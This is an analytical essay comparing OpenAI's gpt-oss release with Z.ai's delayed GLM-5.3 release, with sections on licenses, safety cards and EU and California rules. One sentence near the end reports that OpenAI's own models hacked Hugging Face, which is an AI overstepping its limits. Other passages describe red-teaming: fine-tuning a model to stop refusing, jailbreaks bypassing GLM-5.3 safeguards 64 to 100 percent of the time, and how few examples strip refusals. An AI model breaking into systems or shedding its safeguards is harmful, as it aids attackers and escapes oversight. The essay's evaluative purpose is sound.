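In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In March, he announced that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Competition was therefore part of the background to the plan from the start.

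In June Altman delayed the model until later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. This delay was about capability. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed the release again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and said he didn't know how long this would take. He pointed out that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, wrote that its capabilities were phenomenal but that the team wanted to be proud of it in every respect. Safety may therefore not have been the only thing still unfinished.

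OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5. It argued that people could run the models on their own hardware, that smaller organizations and poorer countries would gain access to good AI, and that American open models would help spread AI built on democratic values. The last reason is political and would apply to any capable model from an American company, however safe it was.

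OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license, with a two-sentence usage policy in which users agree to obey the law. The policy probably can't bind anyone who never agreed to it, but OpenAI loses almost nothing if it fails, because users must obey the law anyway. OpenAI has much longer rules for customers of its hosted models. For gpt-oss, it gave up nearly all control over lawful use and relied on what it had learned before the release.

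### What could a hostile user make of gpt-oss?

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked how dangerous gpt-oss would be if a skilled, well-funded group trained it to be dangerous.

OpenAI's team played the part of attackers. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Few attackers could do this as well as OpenAI, which has its own training systems and some of the world's most experienced staff. If the team could not make the model much more capable, that would be fairly good evidence that others using the same methods would not do much better.

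They compared the retrained versions with o3, an OpenAI model available only as a hosted service, and with the strongest open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for severe risks, o3 was below the "High" level in both areas. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat.

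The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that it was, like o3, below the High threshold. It may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, but on most of the biology tests at least one of them came close without any hostile training. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model. Three outside expert groups had reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. OpenAI probably spent part of the extra time in July on this work, though Altman's announcement did not name the tests.

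The comparison with o3 is the stronger half of the argument because it sets a limit that does not depend on what other companies publish, and gpt-oss could have exceeded it. The limit also affected ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI began treating as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, and kept on its own servers behind extra safeguards. OpenAI was in effect willing to publish the weights of models up to a certain level of danger and sell access to those above it. This arrangement is also profitable, since the hosted models were better.

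The comparison with other open-weight models is weaker because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each improved on the best available model by 5%, the baseline would rise by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single developer would have made a large difference. The comparison is still relevant to one company's choice, since withholding gpt-oss would have protected few people if attackers could use Qwen3 instead, but it sets no limit for the industry as a whole.

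Both comparisons also reflect conditions in August 2025. The weights will remain available as training methods and the tools around models improve, so a later attacker may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could. The study covers only two kinds of catastrophe, and a model well below the High threshold can still write convincing phishing emails.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was the first time, as far as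 they knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay weights.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai initially limited only the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. This was a staged release, which Casper and colleagues had not found in any of the reports they examined in October 2025.

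Hosting the model first gave Z.ai time to watch for misuse. According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training would carry over to a downloaded copy, because it is part of the weights.

Z.ai also set the release date before it had finished testing. In its launch post, quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, it promised that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks." OpenAI, by contrast, had declined to give a date in July 2025. Z.ai could have postponed again if the tests had gone badly, but the promise suggests it had already decided to publish and was using the time to prepare.

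Two weeks may be enough to improve a model's refusals, but if Z.ai wanted to give defenders a head start, it gave them very little time to prepare. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publish it, and a model that finds thousands of flaws creates much more work.

Delaying the weights also had a commercial benefit. Until they were released, no other company could host GLM-5.3, so anyone who wanted the model had to get it from Z.ai. A warning that a product is almost too powerful to release is also good advertising, as OpenAI's critics had said about GPT-2. KrASIA reported that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been impressed, but that is weak evidence of what the company had hoped for.

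### August 25 or August 28?

Two weeks from the announcement was August 28. The Italian IT firm noze reported in *GLM-5.3* that the weights came out on August 25, three days early.

The repository's metadata only partly supports the earlier date. The first eight characters of a Hub repository's identification number record the repository's creation time. For *GLM-5.3* they are 6a8d396a, a base-16 number equal to 1,787,640,170 in decimal. That is the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 06:42 UTC on August 25, 2026.

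Z.ai therefore created the repository on August 25 but may have kept the page private until August 28. The later date better fits noze's own article, which describes the many compressed versions available on September 2 as three days' work. Eight days had passed since August 25.

Commits can't settle the question either, because they don't show when a private page became public. The best evidence would be an archived copy of the page or a download log from those three days. The difference hardly matters for judging Z.ai's decision, because 11 and 14 days are similarly short delays. It would matter to a researcher checking whether Z.ai kept its promise to the day or measuring how quickly "uncensored" copies appeared.

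### The model card's one bullet on hacking

Z.ai advertises GLM-5.3's coding in the first bullet point of its model card. In the second, headed "Emergent Cyber Capability," Z.ai says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a huge collection of text.

Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. This is compatible with the word "emergent" in the heading, because Z.ai may have aimed for some improvement and got much more, or practice at finding flaws may have made the model better at exploiting them. Still, the word makes a skill that Z.ai had worked on sound like an accident. A coder using the codebook above would mark the bullet as capability, not safety, because it names no harm or safeguard.

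The card's test results show where the model improved most. The scores for Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, are there for comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities), percent | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting them), tasks solved of 869 within six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them), average score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

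GLM-5.3 is only somewhat better than its predecessor at finding flaws in programs, but it solved more than three times as many of the ExploitGym tasks, which test the ability to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). Defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them. An exploit can help them prove that a flaw is serious, but attackers can't break in without one. The model therefore improved most at the skill that is more useful for attack.

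The comparison with other open-weight models needs more care. In the two-hour version of ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 36. According to a footnote, Z.ai did not measure the hours by the clock. It adjusted them for how fast each model produces text, using 115 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze interprets this as giving each model the same number of tokens. The footnote more naturally means that Z.ai divided the number of tokens by each model's speed, which would have given the faster model more of them:

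GLM-5.3, 2 hours: 115 × 7,200 seconds = 828,000 tokens

Kimi K3, 2 hours: 40 × 7,200 seconds = 288,000 tokens

Kimi K3, 6 hours: 40 × 21,600 seconds = 864,000 tokens

On this reading, which ignores time spent on anything but writing, it is fairer to compare GLM-5.3 after two hours with Kimi K3 after six. At those points, GLM-5.3 had solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 had solved 70, so GLM-5.3 solved 50% more tasks rather than three times as many. The published figures therefore overstate how much more skilled GLM-5.3 is, though they are still relevant because an attacker with a deadline would also care about speed.

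Z.ai's footnotes are detailed enough to permit this sort of check, and noze rightly praises that detail. The company recorded the number of tasks, the software, the settings and its changes to other people's tests. It wrote nothing about safeguards, the risk of misuse or the delay. Its engineers evidently had time to write careful documentation, so the lack of a risk section is hard to attribute to haste.

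The card would nevertheless match two risk categories in Chae and colleagues' keyword count, simply because a footnote contains the word "capabilities."

It is also unclear what changed while Z.ai held the weights back. The company spent the two weeks on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model card doesn't name those partners or include their findings. It lists the same CyberGym score, 84.5%, that Axios reported on August 14. Z.ai may have left the weights unchanged, or it may have trained the model to refuse more requests and not rerun the test. In the second case, the score would belong to a slightly different model from the one people downloaded.

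### A security review for the largest hosts

GLM-5.2 had a plain MIT license. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it promised an open-source license again, as SiliconANGLE reported, but the weights came with a new license. It follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition.

The condition applies to companies that sell access to the model or to fine-tuning and give customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months, it "must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use," according to noze's summary. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The condition exempts products that build the model into specific features, and services that only pass requests on to another host.

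The clause makes some sense as a safety measure. A large cloud company could very quickly make GLM-5.3 available to millions of customers. Unlike someone with a private copy, the company sees customers' requests, so a review could check whether it screens them and whether it closes the accounts of people who break into other companies' systems. The definition also covers the right kind of service, because a customer who can fine-tune the model can remove its refusals, while someone using a spreadsheet with GLM-5.3 built in mostly can't.

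The threshold makes much less sense as a safety measure. A cloud company with $12 billion in revenue would need a review before hosting the model for a hospital, while a host with $50 million could rent it to anonymous customers who pay in cryptocurrency, without telling Z.ai. The largest companies are also the most likely to have security teams already. A criminal would look for a small host that asks few questions or would use a private copy, and the clause affects neither. The license doesn't forbid hacking or any other use.

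The clause may serve a commercial purpose, since it gives Z.ai some power over the few companies that could undercut its hosted service. Because the review has no published standard, Z.ai can take as long as it likes, and it could make approval easier for a company that agrees to share revenue. The exemptions fit this reading well, since a product with the model built in doesn't compete with Z.ai's sale of access, and a service that passes requests on may even bring Z.ai customers.

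If Z.ai mainly wanted money, it would probably have copied Moonshot, whose license for Kimi K3 requires an agreement from hosts with more than $20 million in revenue. Z.ai's threshold is 500 times as high, which excludes most companies that resell open models, and its clause doesn't require payment. The clause is therefore equally weak as a safeguard and as a way to raise revenue. Perhaps Z.ai wanted to be consulted when a very large company adopts its model but had not decided what it would ask for, or perhaps its lawyers wrote the clause to settle a disagreement between colleagues.

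The release of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, counts somewhat against the safety explanation. Z.ai published it under the ordinary MIT license, with no review. noze reports that people had downloaded it 441,348 times by September 2, compared with 94,403 for the full model. If Flash is much worse at hacking, the difference in licenses is reasonable, but readers can't judge that unless Z.ai publishes Flash's scores on the same exploitation tests.

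The metadata for *GLM-5.3* lists the full model as ungated, although the "trusted access" program had controlled who could use the sensitive functions on Z.ai's servers.

### What outside testers found

On September 17 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a longer analysis that Anthropic published on September 29. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse." In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

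Even the lower success rate leaves little protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeded 64% of the time and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.36³). The true chance could be lower because a model that refuses a request once may be more likely to refuse it again, but the attacker can also use a different technique.

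Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the analysis supports its business strategy as well as its stated concerns. The company had limited its own hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. If open release is dangerous, that choice was right and customers should prefer a supplier like Anthropic. The comparison with Anthropic's own products also favors the company, because the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models," which run on Anthropic's servers, where users can't remove the filters.

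Its main claims have support from outside Anthropic, however. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own model card. The security research firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a single success would be generous when judging a product, but it is reasonable for a weapon because an attacker can often fail several times and try again.

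There is less independent evidence that the safeguards were weak. NIST (2026) evaluated GLM-5.2 in July and found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks. This warning was available a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. More refusal training would have made casual misuse harder, but it could not have solved the problem the delay was supposed to address.

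All these assessments of GLM-5.3 were published too late to affect the release, the earliest about three weeks after the weights. They can still help a bank decide how quickly to repair its systems, or help a government write rules for the next model.

### Users who found the model too strict

People who downloaded GLM-5.3 had nearly the opposite complaint. In late November the discussion tab of *GLM-5.3* listed 17 threads. One was titled "More refusals than 5.2," and another, "Safety Maxxed to oblivion," had seven thumbs-up. Most of the others were about test results, prices and ordinary faults, and the most popular was a thank-you to Z.ai. Only one title was about a danger to other people (whether the model was being used as a tool of war), and none was a request for stronger safeguards.

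Both groups may be right, because a model can refuse a student who innocently asks how a famous computer worm spread and still help an attacker who knows how to phrase the request. Models trained to refuse often respond to a question's wording, which honest users have no reason to disguise. If this happened with GLM-5.3, Z.ai annoyed users without getting much protection from the safeguard.

The first complaint is also slight evidence that Z.ai did something about safety between the two versions. The company may have added the refusals during the two-week delay or months earlier. Finding out which would require comparing the hosted model from August 14 with the published weights.

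### Who benefits more, attackers or defenders?

Besides describing the release's safeguards, Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, which a few companies with closed models would otherwise control, according to Baptista and Chen. This is an argument that openness itself improves safety, and it has some merit, because much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers maintain, and few of them were on Anthropic's list of partners.

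Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, about half of them of at least medium severity and one in code written 40 years ago, SiliconANGLE reports. The company also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says the model could help companies that want a cheaper way to look for hidden bugs. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's capabilities can also benefit defenders.

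But Z.ai could have delivered many of these benefits without publishing the weights. OpenVuln runs on a server, so a volunteer who maintains a small program could have used it, or Z.ai's paid service, while the company kept screening requests. Few small teams can run the model themselves anyway. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, and still about 375 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, which is far more than an ordinary office computer can handle.

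Publishing the weights helps organizations, such as banks and defense ministries, that cannot send their code to an outside company, and especially those that would not send it to a company in China. It also lets several hosts compete on price. But these advantages go mostly to organizations with money and expertise, which were not the ones Z.ai said it wanted to help.

Anthropic's restricted program is the obvious alternative. Fasano and colleagues report that its partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic chose the partners, and the program reached fewer people than an open release could. The partners had months to find vulnerabilities, while Z.ai gave everyone two weeks.

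Restrictions of this kind don't last long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability and found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If Z.ai had waited, another developer might have published something similar by winter. That weakens the case for withholding the model indefinitely, but not the case for waiting another three months, during which people could have repaired many of those 2,400 flaws.

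Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. But OpenAI had also published open weights a year earlier, so it did not oppose all open-weight releases.

### The two decisions compared

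| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for the delay | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas; an earlier delay was for research | Strong hacking ability; time to test and strengthen controls |
| Evidence published before release | None during the delay; the worst-case study came out with the weights | Capability scores and a count of vulnerabilities found |
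| Change made during the delay | Further testing; OpenAI did not announce a change to the model | Z.ai promised stronger controls; the model card lists none |
| Remaining restriction | A policy that users obey the law | A security review for hosts with over $10 billion in revenue |
| Outside check | Three expert groups reviewed the worst-case method before release | Vetted partners before release, with no findings in the card; CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute afterward |

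The second row is less favorable to OpenAI than the company's reputation for a careful release would suggest. Only OpenAI and its chosen reviewers could object to the worst-case study before the release decision was final. Z.ai published its alarming capability scores two weeks before release, which gave critics time to respond, but it did not publish the evidence they needed to judge the safeguards.

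GLM-5.3 would probably have failed both tests that gpt-oss passed. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that can automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice, and Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 in nearly those terms. GLM-5.3 was also clearly better at hacking than other open-weight models, so Z.ai could not have argued that attackers already had something just as good. Z.ai never accepted those tests and had no obligation to. It would be consistent for a developer who believes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers to release the weights of a model that OpenAI would keep on its own servers.

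That belief needs separate evidence, because a worst-case study measures only what an attacker could do. Z.ai would have to show that defenders act on what the model finds before attackers do. The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of this, since a flaw that has been found but not fixed is mainly useful to attackers. Z.ai's case would have been more convincing if the company had reported how many of the 2,400 flaws the software's maintainers had fixed by the day the weights came out.

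## Would standard safety cards, use policies and licenses close the gaps?

Standard safety cards, use policies and licenses would only partly close the gaps. Chae and colleagues propose all three in their 2026 position paper, including a license written for model weights. The card would probably help most, because developers would use it to admit what they haven't tested, and it can accompany any license. The policy and license would give hosts and careful companies clearer rules, but would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it. The law already requires some documentation, though its safety requirements apply mainly to developers of very large models.

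### Three documents with separate jobs

In this proposal, the card informs people, the policy tells them which uses the developer forbids, and the license makes the policy legally binding.

In the first part of the card, the developer names the base model and any other model that influenced the new one, for example by writing training examples or scoring its answers. The second part describes the alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended and refuse harmful requests. If an AI system judged the answers during this training, the developer reports how many of its judgments people checked. A third part covers how the model responds to harmful requests that are direct, reworded, framed as role-play or spread over several messages, and how much work it takes to remove the safeguards.

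Chae and colleagues make standard safety benchmarks optional because they consider a model's origins more important. That ranking is debatable, since a company choosing a chatbot probably cares more about how often it helps with phishing than about which model wrote its training data. But fine-tuning a model even once can make its benchmark scores outdated without changing its origins.

The team adopts Meta's Llama 4 use policy instead of drafting its own. This saves work, but it would make one company's list the standard for everyone.

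The license is a revision of Apache 2.0. It grants permission under "intellectual property or other rights," not just copyright, and attaches the use policy as an exhibit. Anyone who shares a modified model must note the change in its card. The developer can end a user's license if the user seriously breaches the policy.

The naming clause needs more work. Anyone who distributes a model built with the licensed model or its output must start the new model's name with the original's. If somebody merged two models under this license, both names would have to come first.

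### A card for Ewa's model

Ewa, the invented developer in Kraków who fine-tuned Tarn-30B, could fill in a much shortened version of the template like this:

| Field | Entry for Tarn-30B-PL | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Tarn-30B, March release | Training software |
| Changes | Fine-tuned on 60,000 Polish customer-service conversations | Ewa |
| Other models that influenced it | A closed model wrote about 20,000 of the conversations; effect on refusals unknown | Ewa |
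| Source of safety training | Tarnwell's refusal training; Ewa added none | Ewa, with a link to Tarnwell's card |
| Direct requests for phishing emails, in Polish | Refused 71 of 100; Tarn-30B refused 90 of the same 100 | Ewa |
| The same requests over several messages | Not tested | Ewa |
| Effort needed to remove the safeguards | Not tested on this version; 200 training examples were enough for Tarn-30B | Ewa, with a link to Tarnwell's card |
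| Known gaps | Other languages, other kinds of harm, compressed copies | Ewa |
| License and use policy | Tarnwell's license, including its ban on weapons design | The Hub, from the base model's page |

To write this, Ewa had to send 100 requests to each model and read the answers. With so few requests, each refusal rate has a margin of error of six to nine percentage points. She can be fairly sure that her fine-tuning weakened the refusals, but she would probably have missed a drop from 90 to 87 percent.

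Software could fill in the first and last rows without asking Ewa anything. Even that would help, because most models on the Hub don't name a base model. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable cards, tools that pass ancestry information from one model to the next, and cryptographic signatures. A signature can prove who wrote a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is accurate.

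The Hub shouldn't automatically copy a base model's test results to the pages of models built on it. If Tarnwell's English refusal rate (372 of 400) appeared on Ewa's page, readers would think the rate was measured on her model. Under the template, developers may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word, and they are to repeat the safety tests after significant changes.

### What each document can fix

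Developers can use a safety card to mark a risk as "not tested" instead of leaving a blank, though the card can't supply the missing measurement. The template offers this option inconsistently. For leaks of the system prompt (the hidden instructions an application gives a model), the choices are "Resistant," "Vulnerable" and "Not tested." For role-play attacks, there is only a box marked "Resists role-play jailbreaks." If a developer leaves it empty, readers can't tell whether the model failed or nobody tested it. Adding "Not tested" to every line would easily fix this.

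Developers may also know a model's ancestry and prefer not to disclose it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on another model's output, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is true, Moonshot could not have filled in the card's ancestry section honestly without admitting it. This section will therefore be least reliable for the models whose ancestry is most disputed.

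Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if the card had to agree with the policy and the license. This requirement would make it only slightly harder, because the same company writes or chooses all three, and the template lets the company itself certify that they agree. Outside audits, which Chae and colleagues also recommend, would be a better check.

A use policy posted separately from an open-source license may not bind anyone. Attaching it to the license removes the contradiction between the two documents but doesn't get anyone to agree to it. A person who installs a chat program that downloads the weights in the background never sees the policy. Chae and colleagues suggest consent screens at the point of download, but these would miss anyone who gets a copy elsewhere and would make the model a little less open for everyone.

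The new license also can't give developers rights they don't have, so a grant of "other rights" adds little if copyright doesn't cover weights. Enforcement would still depend mainly on hosts. This is the best argument for a standard policy, because a host's moderators, or a bank's lawyers, could learn one list of forbidden uses instead of a different one for every developer.

### Objections and replies

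The most practical objection is that the cards take a lot of work to write. The full template runs to several pages of fields and checkboxes, and developers already doubt that anyone reads long cards. Chae and colleagues reply that consumer labels often fail because ordinary people can't use them, whereas people who build on models are technically capable. This is a reasonable point about readers, but it doesn't reduce the work for whoever writes the card. Chae and colleagues also warn that without voluntary standards, governments may impose heavier ones.

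A better reply is to ask for full cards only where many people would benefit. A small share of the Hub's repositories, roughly 48,000, accounts for nearly all downloads. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes per card, so writing cards for all of these would take about 32,000 hours, spread over thousands of developers. Testing the models would take longer. Hosts could help by running a common set of harmful requests on popular models and adding the results to the cards. They would have to keep some requests secret so that developers couldn't train their models to refuse only the requests in the test.

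Another worry is that a company could complete every field, choose easy tests and look responsible without making its model safer. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and say their template is designed to reduce the risk by having developers report observed behavior. It does so in places, for example with fields for the size of the test set and the most effective way around the safeguards, but many other lines need only a tick. Their idea of giving well-documented models a badge or a higher ranking would make the problem worse unless somebody checked the answers.

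The proposed license also conflicts with open-source principles because it lists forbidden uses. Developers who want to call their models open source will not adopt it, and Google and Meta moved away from such licenses in 2026. But a developer can publish the safety card with a model under Apache 2.0 without first settling the argument about licenses.

Finally, restrictions may bind only people who obey them. A fraudster will ignore the policy, while a hospital's lawyers may avoid even lawful uses if the wording is vague. The proposed exhibit makes users promise not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes. Ewa can't watch the people who download her version, so a cautious lawyer might advise her not to publish it. Restrictions are easier to enforce on very large models that few people can run, because many people reach them through law-abiding companies, such as cloud hosts,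 which can cut off a fraudster's account. This is much less true of a model that fits on a laptop.

Nobody yet knows whether the three documents together would reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of well-documented and poorly documented models over time, but concede that cause and effect would be hard to establish. Developers who document carefully may also train their models more carefully.

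### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe, including as a free download. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, images or video.

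A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. If Tarnwell trained Tarn-30B on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴

Tarnwell is therefore covered. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. An open-source exemption removes the last three duties.

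To qualify for the exemption, Tarnwell must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. Tarnwell could therefore lose the exemption if its model card is nearly empty, although these conditions don't require it to publish a refusal rate.

The license must also qualify for the exemption. The guidelines rule out non-commercial licenses, separate commercial licenses for particular uses and limits triggered by the number of users. The revenue terms for Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 would probably fail. But the guidelines allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" if they are proportionate and rest on objective criteria. Tarnwell's ban on weapons design would probably pass, even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it. The broader Llama 4 policy is less certain to pass, so a small developer who adopted Chae and colleagues'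 license might lose the exemption and have more paperwork to do.

Z.ai's security review for the largest hosts of GLM-5.3 might count as a safety term, but Z.ai has published no criteria for it. Developers may also verify users for safety, but the Commission treats collecting personal data like charging money unless the data is used only for the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A company that passes names from its download form to its sales team would not meet that condition.

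The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models could soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

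Most people who modify models have none of these duties. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If Ewa's 60,000 conversations averaged 800 tokens and she trained on each once, she used about 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations, roughly 1/200,000 of Tarnwell's total. The rules for general-purpose models don't require her to publish a card, although safety information often disappears when a model is modified.

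These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while older models have until August 2, 2027. The EU amended the Act in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the amendments include a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban clearly covers a "nudification" app, but it is less clear whether it covers model weights that somebody could use to build one. The Commission's guidelines predate the amendments, so developers should check them against the new text.

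The amendments did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. The Commission gained its powers on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask for a model to be recalled from the market, but a recall would not affect existing copies of open weights. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

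### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Chae and colleagues say the California law leaves out most open-weight models.

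The developer must publish a report by the time it releases such a model. The report must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report.

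The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Voluntary cards are not subject to such a rule. But the fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning bias. Developers may also redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the omission.

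| Model | EU duties for general-purpose models | California duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ewa's fine-tune (about 9 × 10¹⁸ added) | None | None |
| Tarn-30B (1.8 × 10²⁴) | Copyright policy and training summary; further documentation if the license doesn't qualify | None |
| A model above 10²⁵ | All documentation duties, plus risk assessment and testing | None |
| A model above 10²⁶ | The same | Public report; risk summaries if revenue exceeds $500 million |

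These thresholds may change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices the state still has to make. In August 2026, after its own models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws passed in New York and Illinois.

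### The July 2026 argument about testing

No comparable federal law exists. In July 2026, American companies argued publicly over whether Washington should restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and many others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They oppose "premature restrictions" and want public investment in shared evaluation tools. They argue that open weights improve safety because more people can test a model, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms."

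Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

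Both sides therefore favor testing, but they disagree about whether it should be a condition of release. Amodei has the better argument about timing, because no one can recall the weights if a harm is demonstrated after release. The signatories can reasonably worry about who would set the tests and how long approval would take. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics also say scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open ones came out later, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

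Neither side proposed standard model cards or license terms. Amodei's plan would produce the measurements that many cards lack, but he doesn't ask developers in his post to publish them.

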